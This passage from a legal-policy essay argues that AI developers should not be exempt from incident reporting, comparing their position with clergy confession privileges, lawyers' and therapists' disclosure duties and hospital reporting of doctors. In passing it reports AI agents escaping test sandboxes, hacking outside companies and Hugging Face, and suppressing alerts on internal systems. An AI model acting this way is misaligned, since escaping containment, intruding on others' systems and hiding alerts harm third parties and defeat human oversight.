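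Correcting the fault is only one purpose of a report, and it is the one for which the developer least needs outsiders. Even a perfect repair doesn't help people the incident has already affected. Fischer and Presta report that when Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests at an outside lab, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Changing the test would not have told those companies to check for damage, or warned other developers, whose agents were escaping in similar ways.

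### The autonomy argument

Unlike the other arguments, which depend on the consequences of reporting, the autonomy argument rests on a right, so it would hold even if reports did some good. Some institutions claim authority over their own affairs, and object that a state that can demand an account of every internal failure will soon direct their internal decisions. Churches make the best-known version of this claim.

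No leading AI developer seems to have argued that its internal governance should excuse it from reporting. A developer could still argue that its researchers need to try things that go wrong without explaining each failure to an official. The EU's AI Act gives this idea some legal recognition by exempting research and development before a model reaches the market. Free research also has public value, and a government that received constant reports about unreleased models might be tempted to favour some projects and obstruct others.

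A developer's right to run its own laboratory doesn't extend to other people's computers, so an incident is no longer its private affair once an agent reaches Hugging Face or a Medicare portal. That right is a more plausible reason for not reporting incidents that stay inside the company, such as agents suppressing alerts on its own systems. But outsiders have no way to discover these incidents unless the company reports them, and some may be early signs of a danger to everyone. A company that wants to keep such evidence private would need to explain why its independence matters more than the risk to people who never agreed to take it.

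### Secrets, lawsuits and compelled speech

Companies have other objections to reporting, but these would apply equally to a badly governed developer, so they cannot justify an exemption for companies with good governance. They may justify limits on what a report contains or who can read it.

Trade secrets are the most familiar example, since an account of how an agent escaped might reveal how the company trains or tests its models. SB 53's short, confidential reports reduce this risk. A developer may also redact trade secrets when it publishes its framework or a report on a new model, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The remaining worry is that a company cannot veto Cal OES's decision to pass an incident report to other officials.

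Security is a better reason to be careful about reporting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped through a flaw in software that other companies also used. If a detailed report filed before the vendor fixed the flaw had leaked, criminals could have used it to exploit the flaw. An office that collected many such reports would also attract spies. But a company can tell an authority that agents have escaped, and whom they have reached, without describing the flaw in detail.

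The risk of lawsuits has grown in California. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law that removed a defence in civil suits against AI developers and users, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained while the bill was pending that a defendant would no longer be able to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A report that an agent acted without instructions might once have helped the developer blame the AI. Now it could help a victim show what happened without giving the developer that defence. Companies have reason to dislike this, but victims' interest in the information is at least as strong.

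The constitutional objection is that a reporting duty forces companies to speak, and the First Amendment protects businesses as well as individuals. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making large social media companies report to the state attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced the companies to express views on controversial subjects.

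A frontier developer could try to extend that reasoning to SB 53, because an incident report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For a case of deception, the company would have to state that its model demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a contested judgement. The objection is much weaker for the rest of the report, such as the date of an escape or the systems an agent entered. These are facts, and courts have generally given governments more room to require businesses to disclose facts. If a court objected to the contested part, the legislature could require only the facts and let officials assess the risk.

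## Do religious exemptions from reporting child abuse offer a precedent?

In Montana and Arizona, clergy may lawfully keep certain reports of child abuse from the authorities, and each church largely decides which reports those are. No leading AI developer has openly asked for a similar exemption, but one could reasonably ask why it should have to report an agent that spammed a wiki when a church may stay silent about a crime against a child. Whether the religious exemptions support one for developers depends on what they protect and how they have worked in practice.

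### Confessions and church decisions

Every American state requires certain people to report child abuse that they know about or reasonably suspect, according to Church Law & Tax's *When Does the Clergy-Penitent Privilege Exempt Reporting Child Abuse?* Washington's list includes nurses, school staff, pharmacists and psychologists. They only have to report the suspicion, and the police or a child-protection agency then finds out whether it is true. Many states also list clergy, but more than two dozen excuse them from reporting what they hear in confession, according to The Daily World. It counted seven states that require clergy to report and allow no such exception.

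The clergy-penitent privilege is a rule of evidence that excuses clergy from testifying about a confession. Being excused from testifying is different from being excused from reporting, as the Arizona Supreme Court explained in *Doe v. The Corporation* (2026). In Arizona, a priest can refuse to testify about a confession in a child abuse case, but the provision that allows this also states that it does not release him from the duty to report. A separate provision, with its own conditions, excuses him from reporting.

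Churches also have a constitutional right to run their internal affairs, known as church autonomy. In *Hosanna-Tabor* (2012), a teacher who was also a commissioned minister claimed that a Lutheran school had fired her for threatening to sue under disability law. The US Supreme Court unanimously barred her lawsuit because the First Amendment lets churches choose their own ministers. The justices distinguished a church's internal decisions from outward physical acts, which governments have more freedom to regulate. They left open whether ministers could bring other kinds of lawsuit.

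The privilege therefore protects certain communications. If a man confesses to his bishop that he has abused a child, it may keep the bishop from testifying. Church autonomy protects certain decisions, so if the church then expels the man, a court cannot order it to take him back. Neither protection obviously excuses a church from telling the police that a child is in danger. But courts in Montana and Arizona have let churches decide which communications are confidential, and this has made the exemption from reporting much wider.

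### How a disciplinary process became exempt in Montana

The Montana Supreme Court recounts the facts of the case in *Nunez v. Watchtower Bible and Tract Society of New York, Inc.* (2020). In 1998 Holly McGowan, who belonged to a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation in Thompson Falls, told an elder that her stepfather, Maximo Reyes, had molested her. Two other elders dismissed the accusation because church rules required a confession or a second witness. The abuse got worse, and Reyes raped her many times before she was old enough to leave home.

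In 2004 Holly's brother Peter told an elder that Reyes had abused him as well, and she confirmed it in a letter. The elder phoned the legal department of Watchtower, a Jehovah's Witnesses organisation in New York, and a lawyer told him that Montana law did not require him to report. Three elders formed a "judicial committee", believed the siblings, expelled Reyes and sent a written account to New York. They readmitted him a year later and never contacted the police.

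The elders did not know that Reyes had been abusing his step-granddaughter, Alexis Nunez, since 2002. The abuse lasted from when she was five until she was ten, and much of it happened after the elders had concluded that he was an abuser. Nunez and Holly McGowan sued in 2016. The trial judge ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses had broken Montana's reporting law, and a jury awarded Nunez $4 million in compensation and $31 million in punitive damages.

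Montana requires clergy to report suspected abuse but excuses them when "canon law, church doctrine, or established church practice" obliges them to keep what they heard secret. Nunez argued that secrecy was optional, since one elder had admitted he could have gone to the authorities, and that the accusations had already reached several elders, family members and two organisations in New York. The Montana Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that an elder who reported abuse would be breaking a church rule, even if the church left his punishment to God, and that the church regarded its whole investigation as confidential, however many elders took part.

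Nunez warned that the reporting law would mean very little if each religion could define "confidential" as it liked. The justices replied that the legislature had made this choice in 1991, when it added clergy to the list of reporters. The legislature had written two exceptions. One already covered confidential statements and confessions whose speakers did not consent to disclosure, so the other had to cover something more. The justices also worried that a narrow reading would protect a Catholic's private confession but not a Jehovah's Witness's disclosure to a committee of elders. They reversed the ruling against the church and ordered judgment in its favour, which overturned the $35 million verdict.

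*Nunez* is mainly a decision about the wording of a statute. The justices considered constitutional concerns when interpreting it, but they did not hold that the Constitution required Montana to exempt the Jehovah's Witnesses. They also declined to say whether the legislature could have chosen to protect children better.

The exemption covered much more than a penitent's secret. It also let the elders keep quiet about the accusations of two victims, one of whom testified that she had written her letter so that the abuse could be stopped, "not just for myself but for others". The Jehovah's Witnesses told the court that elders do report child abuse if the law requires it, so their doctrine apparently left room for a reporting duty. The elders stayed silent because a lawyer told them that Montana law allowed it, which it did because silence was their established practice.

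### The Latter-day Saints in Arizona

In the Arizona case, Paul Adams confessed around 2011 to John Herrod, his bishop in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, that he had sexually abused one of his children. Herrod had Adams repeat the confession in front of Adams's wife. The next bishop convened a disciplinary council, where Adams admitted the abuse again, and the church expelled him.

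Herrod had urged Adams to turn himself in, or his wife to report him, but neither did, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *U.S. Supreme Court is asked to overturn Arizona church confessions ruling*. Herrod later told police that church officials had told him not to report Adams, according to Axios' *Lawsuit against Mormon church moves forward in sexual abuse case* (2025). Adams went on abusing his children for years. In 2017, after the Department of Homeland Security found a video of the abuse online, prosecutors charged both parents. Adams killed himself in jail before his trial, and his wife went to prison.

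Three of the children sued the church and the two bishops. Arizona requires anyone who reasonably believes that a child has been abused to report it immediately, but clergy may withhold a confession or "confidential communication" if they determine that this is "reasonable and necessary within the concepts of the religion". In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that a jury should hear the case. It thought jurors might find that Herrod had merely watched Adams confess to his wife, or that Adams had given up any secrecy by speaking to the council. They might also find that staying silent had violated the church's own handbook, which called for disclosure when necessary to prevent serious injury.

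On 30 July 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court threw out that decision 7–0. No one disputed that the church had added the handbook passage after these events. More importantly, the justices held that a judge or jury generally may not ask whether clergy applied their own doctrine correctly, unless there is evidence of fraud or of collusion for a secular purpose, such as avoiding legal responsibility. They also deferred to the church on which conversations were confidential, so what Adams told the council stayed confidential even if some of those present were not clergy.

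The justices relied on *Hosanna-Tabor* for the rule that courts may not check whether a church followed its own procedures. *Hosanna-Tabor* was a weak precedent for the Arizona case because it concerned a church's choice of minister, not a duty to protect children from a crime. But the justices were also applying an exemption written by Arizona's legislature, under which the test is the clergy member's own judgement. They did not rule that clergy could have stayed silent without that exemption.

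The Arizona exemption has some limits. A church that relies on it must show what its doctrine is. The exemption also doesn't cover a clergy member's own observations of the child, so a bishop who saw suspicious injuries could not claim it for them.

The children's lawyers asked the court to reconsider in August, arguing that at least 35 people had learned of the abuse through the church's disciplinary process, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Lawyers for molested girls ask AZ Supreme Court to reconsider church immunity*. In November they petitioned the US Supreme Court, which can refuse the case. They accept that Arizona protects what clergy hear in confession, but object to letting each church decide what else is secret. KJZZ's *Petition asks U.S. Supreme Court to consider AZ ruling on religious groups* (2026) reported that they also think the ruling violates the First Amendment's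 Establishment Clause, which forbids the government to establish a religion.

If a church can define both its doctrine and the legal terms that refer to it, the courts have little left to interpret. This is a better argument than pointing out how odd it sounds to call something confidential when 35 people know it, since companies routinely share secrets among more employees than that.

Arizona's legislature could narrow the exemption. In 2026 it considered House Bill 2039, which would have made it a felony for a priest not to report ongoing or threatened abuse he learned of in the confessional. The bill failed, according to *Priests can't be forced to break seal of confession* from LifeSiteNews, a campaigning site that defends the secrecy of confession.

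### Why Washington could not end the exemption

Washington's legislature passed a law of this kind in 2025, but it failed in court because it treated another group better than clergy.

The legal test goes back to *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), in which the US Supreme Court let Oregon deny unemployment benefits to two men who had lost their jobs for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a religious ceremony. Under *Smith*, a state can usually enforce a law that burdens religion if the law is neutral and generally applicable. The Court has since made general applicability harder to prove. In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), it ruled that a law fails the test if officials can grant individual exemptions, or if the law permits secular conduct that undermines the government's aim in a similar way. Under *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a law also fails the test if it treats any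 comparable secular activity more favourably than religious exercise. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to whatever the government is trying to protect.

A law that fails this test can survive only if it passes strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves an interest of the highest order and restricts religion no more than necessary.

Washington's Senate Bill 5375 would have required clergy to report child abuse however they learned of it, with up to 364 days in jail for failing to do so. The bill's supporters feared that existing law left children unprotected, according to Canopy Forum's *Washington State and the Priest-Penitent Privilege Redux*. Catholic bishops and priests sued, and told the court that they would accept criminal penalties rather than comply. Catholic doctrine forbids a priest to reveal a confession for any reason, and even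 the person who confessed cannot release him from this duty. A priest who directly breaks it incurs automatic excommunication.

Judge David Estudillo blocked enforcement against the state's Catholic priests on 18 July 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect. He explained his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Around the time it passed the clergy bill, the legislature also exempted university lawyers, and staff working under them, from reporting abuse they learned about while representing a client. It gave lawyers this exemption while taking one away from clergy, although both bills affected the state's interest in protecting children. The state said it wanted to help university legal clinics, but the exemption covered every lawyer a university employed, including those who didn't work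 in a clinic.

Washington could reasonably argue that the bill gave clergy the same duty as psychologists and nurses, who already had to report abuse even if they learned of it in confidence. Under *Tandon*, however, a state cannot defend a law by pointing to secular groups it treats as strictly as religious ones. It has to justify treating other secular groups better. Clergy were also the only professionals who lost an existing exemption. One of the bill's co-sponsors had said that religious communities could change any rules that conflicted with state law. Estudillo thought such remarks might show that legislators had deliberately targeted religion, but he left that question for later.

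He also thought Washington could have protected children with a less restrictive law, since about 25 other states required clergy to report but made an exception for confession. The plaintiffs had asked for little more than such an exception, and they accepted that states can require clergy to report in most situations.

The ruling was preliminary, but in October 2025 the court made the injunction permanent by agreement, and both sides promised not to appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Etienne v. Ferguson*. The injunction protects Catholic confession and other privileged communications with clergy. The Washington State Attorney General's Office stressed that clergy must still report abuse they learn about in other ways. The federal government had also joined the case against the law, claiming that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection,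 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Paul D Etienne v Robert Ferguson*.

The decision does not bind courts in other states. Estudillo also did not decide whether church autonomy would protect confession from a law that gave no one a confidentiality exemption. Such a law would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than Washington's did.

### What churches did with what they knew

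Lawsuits are a poor guide to how churches usually handle abuse, because people sue when something has gone wrong. Public inquiries can look at an institution's files more broadly. In 2015 Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse examined the Jehovah's Witnesses. Its lawyers told a public hearing that the organisation had recorded allegations against 1,006 members since 1950 and had reported none of them to secular authorities.

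These were allegations rather than convictions, and Australian law did not always require elders to report. Still, it is hard to believe that calling the police would have been wrong in every case over more than sixty years. The elders in Montana appear to have followed the organisation's normal practice.

In 2017 Australia's Royal Commission recommended that clergy be required to report child sexual abuse even if they learned of it in confession. Victoria passed such a law in 2019, and Queensland did in 2020. Australian states have more freedom to do this than American ones, because the religious freedom clause in Australia's constitution binds only the federal government.

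The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, which covered England and Wales, found that the Catholic Church had received more than 900 complaints between 1970 and 2015 and had repeatedly put its reputation ahead of children's welfare. In 2022 the inquiry recommended a legal duty to report with no exception for confession. In 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a weaker duty for England. As introduced, the bill set no criminal penalty for simply failing to report, but made it a crime to stop somebody else from reporting.

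Churches can also improve their own rules. Archbishop Paul Etienne told the court in Washington that his archdiocese's policy went further than state law by requiring clergy and lay staff to report suspected abuse to the authorities, except for what a priest hears in confession. Such a policy is good governance partly because it gets information to people outside the church.

### Could a developer make the same claim?

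Of these cases, *Nunez* would help a developer most. The exemption there covered an institution's whole disciplinary process, which involved investigators, legal advice, standard forms and locked records, much like a company's incident review. The Montana justices accepted the institution's own account of what had to stay confidential. The Arizona justices quoted the US Supreme Court's view that judges cannot be expected to understand every role in every religion, and officials may be no better able to understand a training run.

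A developer could add that legislators already protect private conversations with priests, even though they know that some child abusers will stay free as a result. LifeSiteNews reports that Paul Cassell, a law professor at the University of Utah, defends this protection by arguing that a remorseful abuser is unlikely to confess if it will lead the police to him. The priest would then have no chance to persuade him to turn himself in, and the police would know no more than before. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their admissions might also say less. The developer might argue that if the need for candour can justify silence about child abuse, it can surely justify silence about an incident in which nobody got hurt.

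The argument has some force for an engineer's admission, but not for the incident itself. A priest knows about the abuse because somebody chose to tell him. OpenAI could learn what its agents had done from its own logs, which would have contained the same evidence even if the company had known it would have to report the incident. A developer might respond to a reporting duty by keeping fewer logs, but a legislature can require it to keep them, whereas it can't require an abuser to confess. Arizona similarly exempts what a bishop hears in confidence but not what he personally observes of the child, and a company's log of an agent's behaviour is much closer to an observation than to a confession.

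The courts also deferred to churches because the First Amendment keeps judges out of religious doctrine, a reason that does not apply to companies. Judges can hear expert evidence about whether a sandbox was secure, and California's attorney general can already take a large developer to court for breaking its own safety framework. The Arizona justices refused to let a jury decide the equivalent question about the Latter-day Saints' handbook. A developer also could not rely on *Tandon* to challenge a law for treating other businesses better, because a state that regulates ordinary commerce can usually treat companies differently if it has a rational reason. That is why California can fine large developers for not reporting and spare small ones.

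Religious doctrine also constrains a priest more than a safety framework constrains a company. A priest cannot rewrite the rules of confession, but a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes its reasons. If a developer's own confidentiality policy could excuse it from reporting, the developer could in effect exempt itself. *Nunez* shows how this might happen, but the best reason for tolerating it there is that the Jehovah's Witnesses' practice is religious.

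People who join a church accept some of its authority over them. The Montana justices noted that Holly McGowan had expected the elders to deal with the matter internally. Such consent is a weak justification for silence about crimes against children, who rarely choose their religion. AI developers lack even that justification for withholding information from outside companies such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to let OpenAI's safety committees decide what it should know.

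The comparison fits best when applied to the victims, and it does not help the developer. Both churches investigated and imposed their most serious penalty, expulsion, but Reyes and Adams still had access to children, whom the police might have protected. A developer has more power over an agent because it can shut the agent down, but it has no such power over whatever the agent has already taken or left behind on other people's computers.

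A developer could still draw on Arizona's rules on testimony, which let a clergy member refuse to testify about a confession but do not remove the duty to report. A legislature could similarly keep an engineer's admissions out of court while still requiring her employer to report the incident.

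## What may lawyers, doctors and therapists withhold from the authorities?

Lawyers, doctors and therapists hear secrets, as priests do, and the law lets them keep most of what they hear confidential. Courts and legislatures protect these conversations because people who feared exposure might not seek help, or might lie to the person helping them. This candour argument doesn't depend on a right to religious freedom, and lawmakers accepted it long before anyone applied it to companies.

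The same professions have also claimed the power to discipline their own members, mostly on the grounds that only fellow professionals have the expertise to judge their work. Confidentiality and self-discipline are easy to confuse because both keep information from outsiders, but they protect different people. If a patient tells her doctor about a drug habit, the secret is hers, and she can allow him to disclose it. Self-discipline is meant to protect the public from bad professionals, although it can also shield them from public scrutiny. A legislature can abolish either one without changing the other.

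### What a lawyer may reveal about a client

Each American state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually by adapting model rules from the American Bar Association. Model *Rule 1.6* (2024) forbids lawyers to reveal information about their work for a client unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. One exception lets a lawyer reveal what is necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Another covers a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause someone substantial financial injury, but only if the client has used the lawyer's services to further it.

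Under the model rule, the lawyer may disclose information in these cases but doesn't have to. Illinois lawyers, however, must reveal what is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*. Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger* reports that every state either requires or allows some disclosure of this kind.

The ABA used to allow such a disclosure only if the death or injury was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers' competing obligations* illustrated the problem with a hypothetical company that hides a plutonium spill. The plutonium might take years to reach the groundwater, so the company's lawyer could not warn anyone, even if deaths were certain. The ABA then dropped the imminence requirement. Its official comment on the rule, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, now uses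 the example of a client who accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water risk a life-threatening disease and the disclosure would reduce the number of victims.

Lawyers have some of the strictest duties of secrecy in American life, yet this rule lets them speak before anybody falls ill. By contrast, a developer's duty to report under California's SB 53 mostly starts with an injury.

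### Reporting inside a client organisation

A company's lawyer represents the company, not its managers. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), which follow the ABA's Rule 1.13 here, require a lawyer to act on learning that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially. The lawyer normally takes the matter to someone more senior, and if necessary to the board. Minnesota's commentary on the rule, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, advises lawyers to minimise the risk of revealing anything to outsiders while they do this.

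If the board refuses to deal with a clear violation, the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* lets the lawyer tell outsiders, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation, not to anyone else. This permission doesn't cover lawyers the organisation has hired to investigate a suspected violation or defend it against a claim. The District of Columbia rejected the permission, according to the D.C. Bar.

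Suppose an in-house lawyer at an AI developer learns that the company's agents have broken into another business and that managers intend to say nothing. If the law required a report, Rule 1.13 would normally require the lawyer to raise the matter with the board. If the law didn't require one, as was probably true of most of the 2026 incidents, silence might not be a violation that the lawyer had to escalate. If the board chose silence, the lawyer could seldom warn the victim unless somebody's life or health was in danger, so the rule does little for people outside the company.

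### Reporting other lawyers

Under the ABA's Rule 8.3, lawyers must also report one another to the appropriate authority when they know of a breach of the professional rules that raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty or fitness. The ABA Journal's *Should it be an ethical obligation to report other lawyers* explains that a self-regulating profession depends on its members to police one another, and that lawyers are often the first to know about a colleague's misconduct. The competence argument also starts from what insiders know, but the legal profession treats that knowledge as the reason they must report.

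Rule 8.3 has exceptions. Nebraska's version, *§ 3-508.3. Reporting professional misconduct* (Nebraska Judicial Branch), does not require lawyers to disclose client confidences or anything they learn in an approved programme that helps lawyers with personal problems.

The best-known case on the duty is *In re Himmel*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1988. Tammy Forsberg had been injured in a motorcycle accident, and her lawyer, John Casey, settled her claim for $35,000 and kept the money, including the $23,233.34 that should have gone to her. In 1983 she hired James Himmel to get her share back. He drafted an agreement under which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not take him to court or complain to the disciplinary authorities. Casey didn't pay, so Himmel sued him and won a judgment of $100,000. Himmel recovered $10,400 for Forsberg and charged her nothing.

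Himmel never reported Casey, because Forsberg had told him to do nothing except recover her money. One disciplinary panel recommended a private reprimand and another recommended dismissing the case, but the Illinois Supreme Court suspended Himmel for a year. It held that a client's instructions cannot release a lawyer from a duty owed as an officer of the court. Attorney-client privilege didn't protect him either, because Forsberg had discussed the theft in front of her mother and her fiancé, and Himmel had discussed it, with her consent, with an insurance company and Casey.

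The case is a good test of the sufficiency argument because Himmel had done a decent job for his own client. A private settlement can compensate one victim without protecting later ones, and the official who prosecuted Himmel pointed out that Casey had taken many other clients' money after Himmel should have reported him.

The decision is so well known that Illinois lawyers use "Himmel" as a verb, according to the Illinois Courts' *Attorney Discipline* (2019). If eight lawyers know that a colleague has stolen a laptop, all eight must report it, even if they know that one of them has already done so. The duty requires more than a suspicion, but lawyers don't have to be certain or investigate. Of the 4,083 calls that the state's ethics helpline received in 2018, 288 were about when to report another lawyer.

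### How California's State Bar handled Thomas Girardi

California was the last state to adopt a rule like this, after a scandal. Thomas Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles lawyer, stole millions of dollars from his clients' settlements. The State Bar of California, the public agency that licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, opened 205 disciplinary matters about him over 40 years, according to its *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022). About 120 of them involved the accounts in which lawyers hold clients' money. The agency had opened 136 of the 205 before December 2020, when creditors tried to force his firm into bankruptcy, but it did not discipline him publicly until his disbarment in 2022.

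There were enough of those complaints to need explaining, though some may have been unfounded, since a lawyer with thousands of clients will disappoint a few of them. The State Bar commissioned two inquiries. For the first, which cost about $25,000, a lawyer named Alyse Lazar read 115 closed files. She found that officials had closed complaints without investigating them fully, or despite facts that warranted discipline. She found no evidence in the files that Girardi had influenced anybody.

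The second inquiry cost about $1.2 million, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). A law firm spent 16 months on it, issued 23 subpoenas and interviewed 74 witnesses. It found that Girardi's firm had given one State Bar employee and his wife gifts and payments worth an estimated $1 million or more. People with conflicts of interest had closed eight of the cases against Girardi. Senior officials had also dismissed two staff lawyers who were pressing for discipline, in what the State Bar described as "questionable terminations". A review of the paperwork alone would have missed this corruption and suggested only carelessness.

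State law made most of the State Bar's investigations confidential. The State Bar says this helps complainants and witnesses speak freely, which is probably true. Confidentiality also meant that someone choosing a lawyer could not find out how many earlier clients had complained about Girardi.

Some of Girardi's colleagues knew more than the clients did. *Ex-Girardi Atty Says Probation's Enough For Role In Theft* (Wood, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a former lawyer at the firm, who had admitted helping Girardi steal from the families of plane crash victims, asked for probation. In June the State Bar had accused another, Robert Finnerty, of hiding the theft of millions from a family's $53 million settlement. *Ex-Girardi Atty Hid Firm's Diversion Of Funds, State Bar Says* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that Finnerty's lawyer replied that Finnerty was taking the blame for his boss.

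Since August 2023, the California Supreme Court's *Approval of Rule 8.3 of the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023) has required lawyers to report another lawyer "without undue delay" if they know of credible evidence that the lawyer has committed a crime, or acted dishonestly, in a way that raises a substantial question about that lawyer's fitness. They may wait if reporting sooner would materially harm a client. They can also report anonymously, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

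Lawyers filed 604 complaints between August 2023 and March 2024, 82% more than in the same months a year earlier (Karp, 2024, *Calif. 'Snitch Rule' Drives Atty Ethics Reports ... And Confusion*). They filed about 380 of these (63%) under the new rule. The total rose by only about 270, so some of the lawyers who cited the rule would probably have complained anyway. The State Bar's chief prosecutor thought the rule explained at least part of the rise but could not be sure.

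The lawyers who advise other lawyers on ethics were less impressed. One told Karp that most of his callers wanted a clever reason not to report. Another said his colleagues around the country could not think of any prosecution for failing to report, although there was one in *Himmel*. Several thought that anxious lawyers were reporting things they didn't need to. The State Bar may struggle to use the extra information. It opened a record 21,205 cases from all sources in the year to June 2025 but disciplined 154 lawyers, down from 229 the year before, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Cases can take years, so this doesn't show that the rule has failed.

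### Therapists and the duty to protect a stranger

Professional rules mostly let lawyers choose whether to warn a potential victim. The California Supreme Court gave therapists less choice in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). It decided the case before any trial, so it took the facts from the complaint filed by the victim's parents.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wrote to the campus police, asking them to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, had the copies destroyed and ordered staff to take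 no further steps to confine Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her two months after telling Moore of his plan.

The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. It accepted that therapists often cannot predict violence, and required only reasonable care of them.

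Justice William Clark dissented because he thought fewer dangerous people would seek treatment, those who did would reveal less, and violence would increase as a result. Opponents of any reporting duty could make a similar argument.

California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states require therapists to act, some only permit it, and the Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty.

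These differences let researchers test Clark's prediction. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates in states that adopted different rules at different times, after allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by 5%. He attributes the increase to patients avoiding treatment or hiding their intentions, or to therapists avoiding dangerous patients.

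If Edwards is right, a duty meant to save lives has led to deaths, and the candour argument has much stronger support than surveys of people's intentions could give it. But 5% of all homicides is a large effect for a rule about therapy, since most killers do not tell a therapist their plans. Other things that affect violence may also have changed when states changed their laws, and homicide rates cannot show what patients said or left out. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch (1984), in *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality*, surveyed therapists and found that many believed the decision always required a warning, although the court had asked only for reasonable care. Some of any harm may therefore come from therapists misunderstanding the duty.

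### What hospitals must report about doctors

Doctors also owe their patients confidentiality, but state laws commonly require them to report matters such as gunshot wounds and some infectious diseases. Reports about doctors themselves raise a different problem. Before 1990, a surgeon who lost a hospital's permission to operate there could often start again in another state without anybody finding out.

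Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990, to prevent this. A hospital must report a doctor if it restricts or removes his clinical privileges (his permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days because of his competence or conduct. It must also report a doctor who gives up those privileges while under investigation, or in return for the hospital not investigating. Anyone who pays to settle a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the payment. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards, but patients cannot look up their own doctors.

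Hospitals have reported far less than officials expected. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found in 1995 that about three-quarters of hospitals had reported nobody in the data bank's first three years or so. The consumer group Public Citizen found in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009) that nearly half had still never reported anyone by the end of 2007. The government had predicted 5,000 hospital reports a year, but the average was about 650. A small hospital might go years without needing to discipline a doctor, but that is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. Public Citizen also described hospitals that kept suspensions to 30 days or less to avoid having to report them.

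In 2012 a hospital in Plano, Texas, let Christopher Duntsch, a spinal surgeon, resign after his operations had left one patient dead and others badly injured. ProPublica reported in *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018) that the hospital did not have to tell the National Practitioner Data Bank, because he had left voluntarily and an earlier suspension had lasted less than 31 days. Duntsch moved to a hospital in Dallas, where within days one of his patients died and another was severely injured. He is now serving a life sentence.

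The 30-day threshold spares hospitals from reporting trivial matters, which probably seemed sensible, but it also lets them choose whether to report, because they set the length of the suspension. SB 53's exclusion for deception tests leaves developers a similar choice.

### How English lawyers lost part of their self-regulation

In England and Wales, the Law Society used to represent solicitors, write their rules and handle complaints about them. The Bar Council did much the same for barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court. The organisations that lobbied for lawyers therefore also decided whether lawyers had treated their clients badly. By the early 2000s clients were objecting that the Law Society handled complaints slowly and poorly, and the government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system. In 2004 he recommended that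 the professional bodies separate regulating lawyers from representing them.

Parliament largely agreed. The Legal Services Act 2007 created the Legal Services Board, with a lay chair and a non-lawyer majority, to oversee the regulators. Each professional body had to keep its regulatory arm independent, so the Solicitors Regulation Authority now makes and enforces the rules for solicitors while the Law Society represents them. Parliament also moved clients' complaints about poor service from the profession to an independent Legal Ombudsman.

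Lawyers kept some of their old power. Each regulator still specialises in one branch of the profession, and solicitors still sit on the tribunal that can strike off other solicitors. More importantly, Parliament left English clients with the same right to confidential advice as they had before 2007, although the profession now has much less power to judge itself, so confidentiality evidently doesn't depend on self-regulation.

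California made a similar change through smaller reforms. The State Bar gave up its functions as a professional association in 2018, and its board no longer includes anyone elected by lawyers.

Independent regulators can still fail. When the English law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023, about £60 million of its clients' money was missing. An inquiry commissioned by the Legal Services Board concluded that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately or effectively. Unlike in the Girardi case, an outside body had the authority to investigate the regulator without being invited, and it did so within about a year.

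### Which role would an AI developer play?

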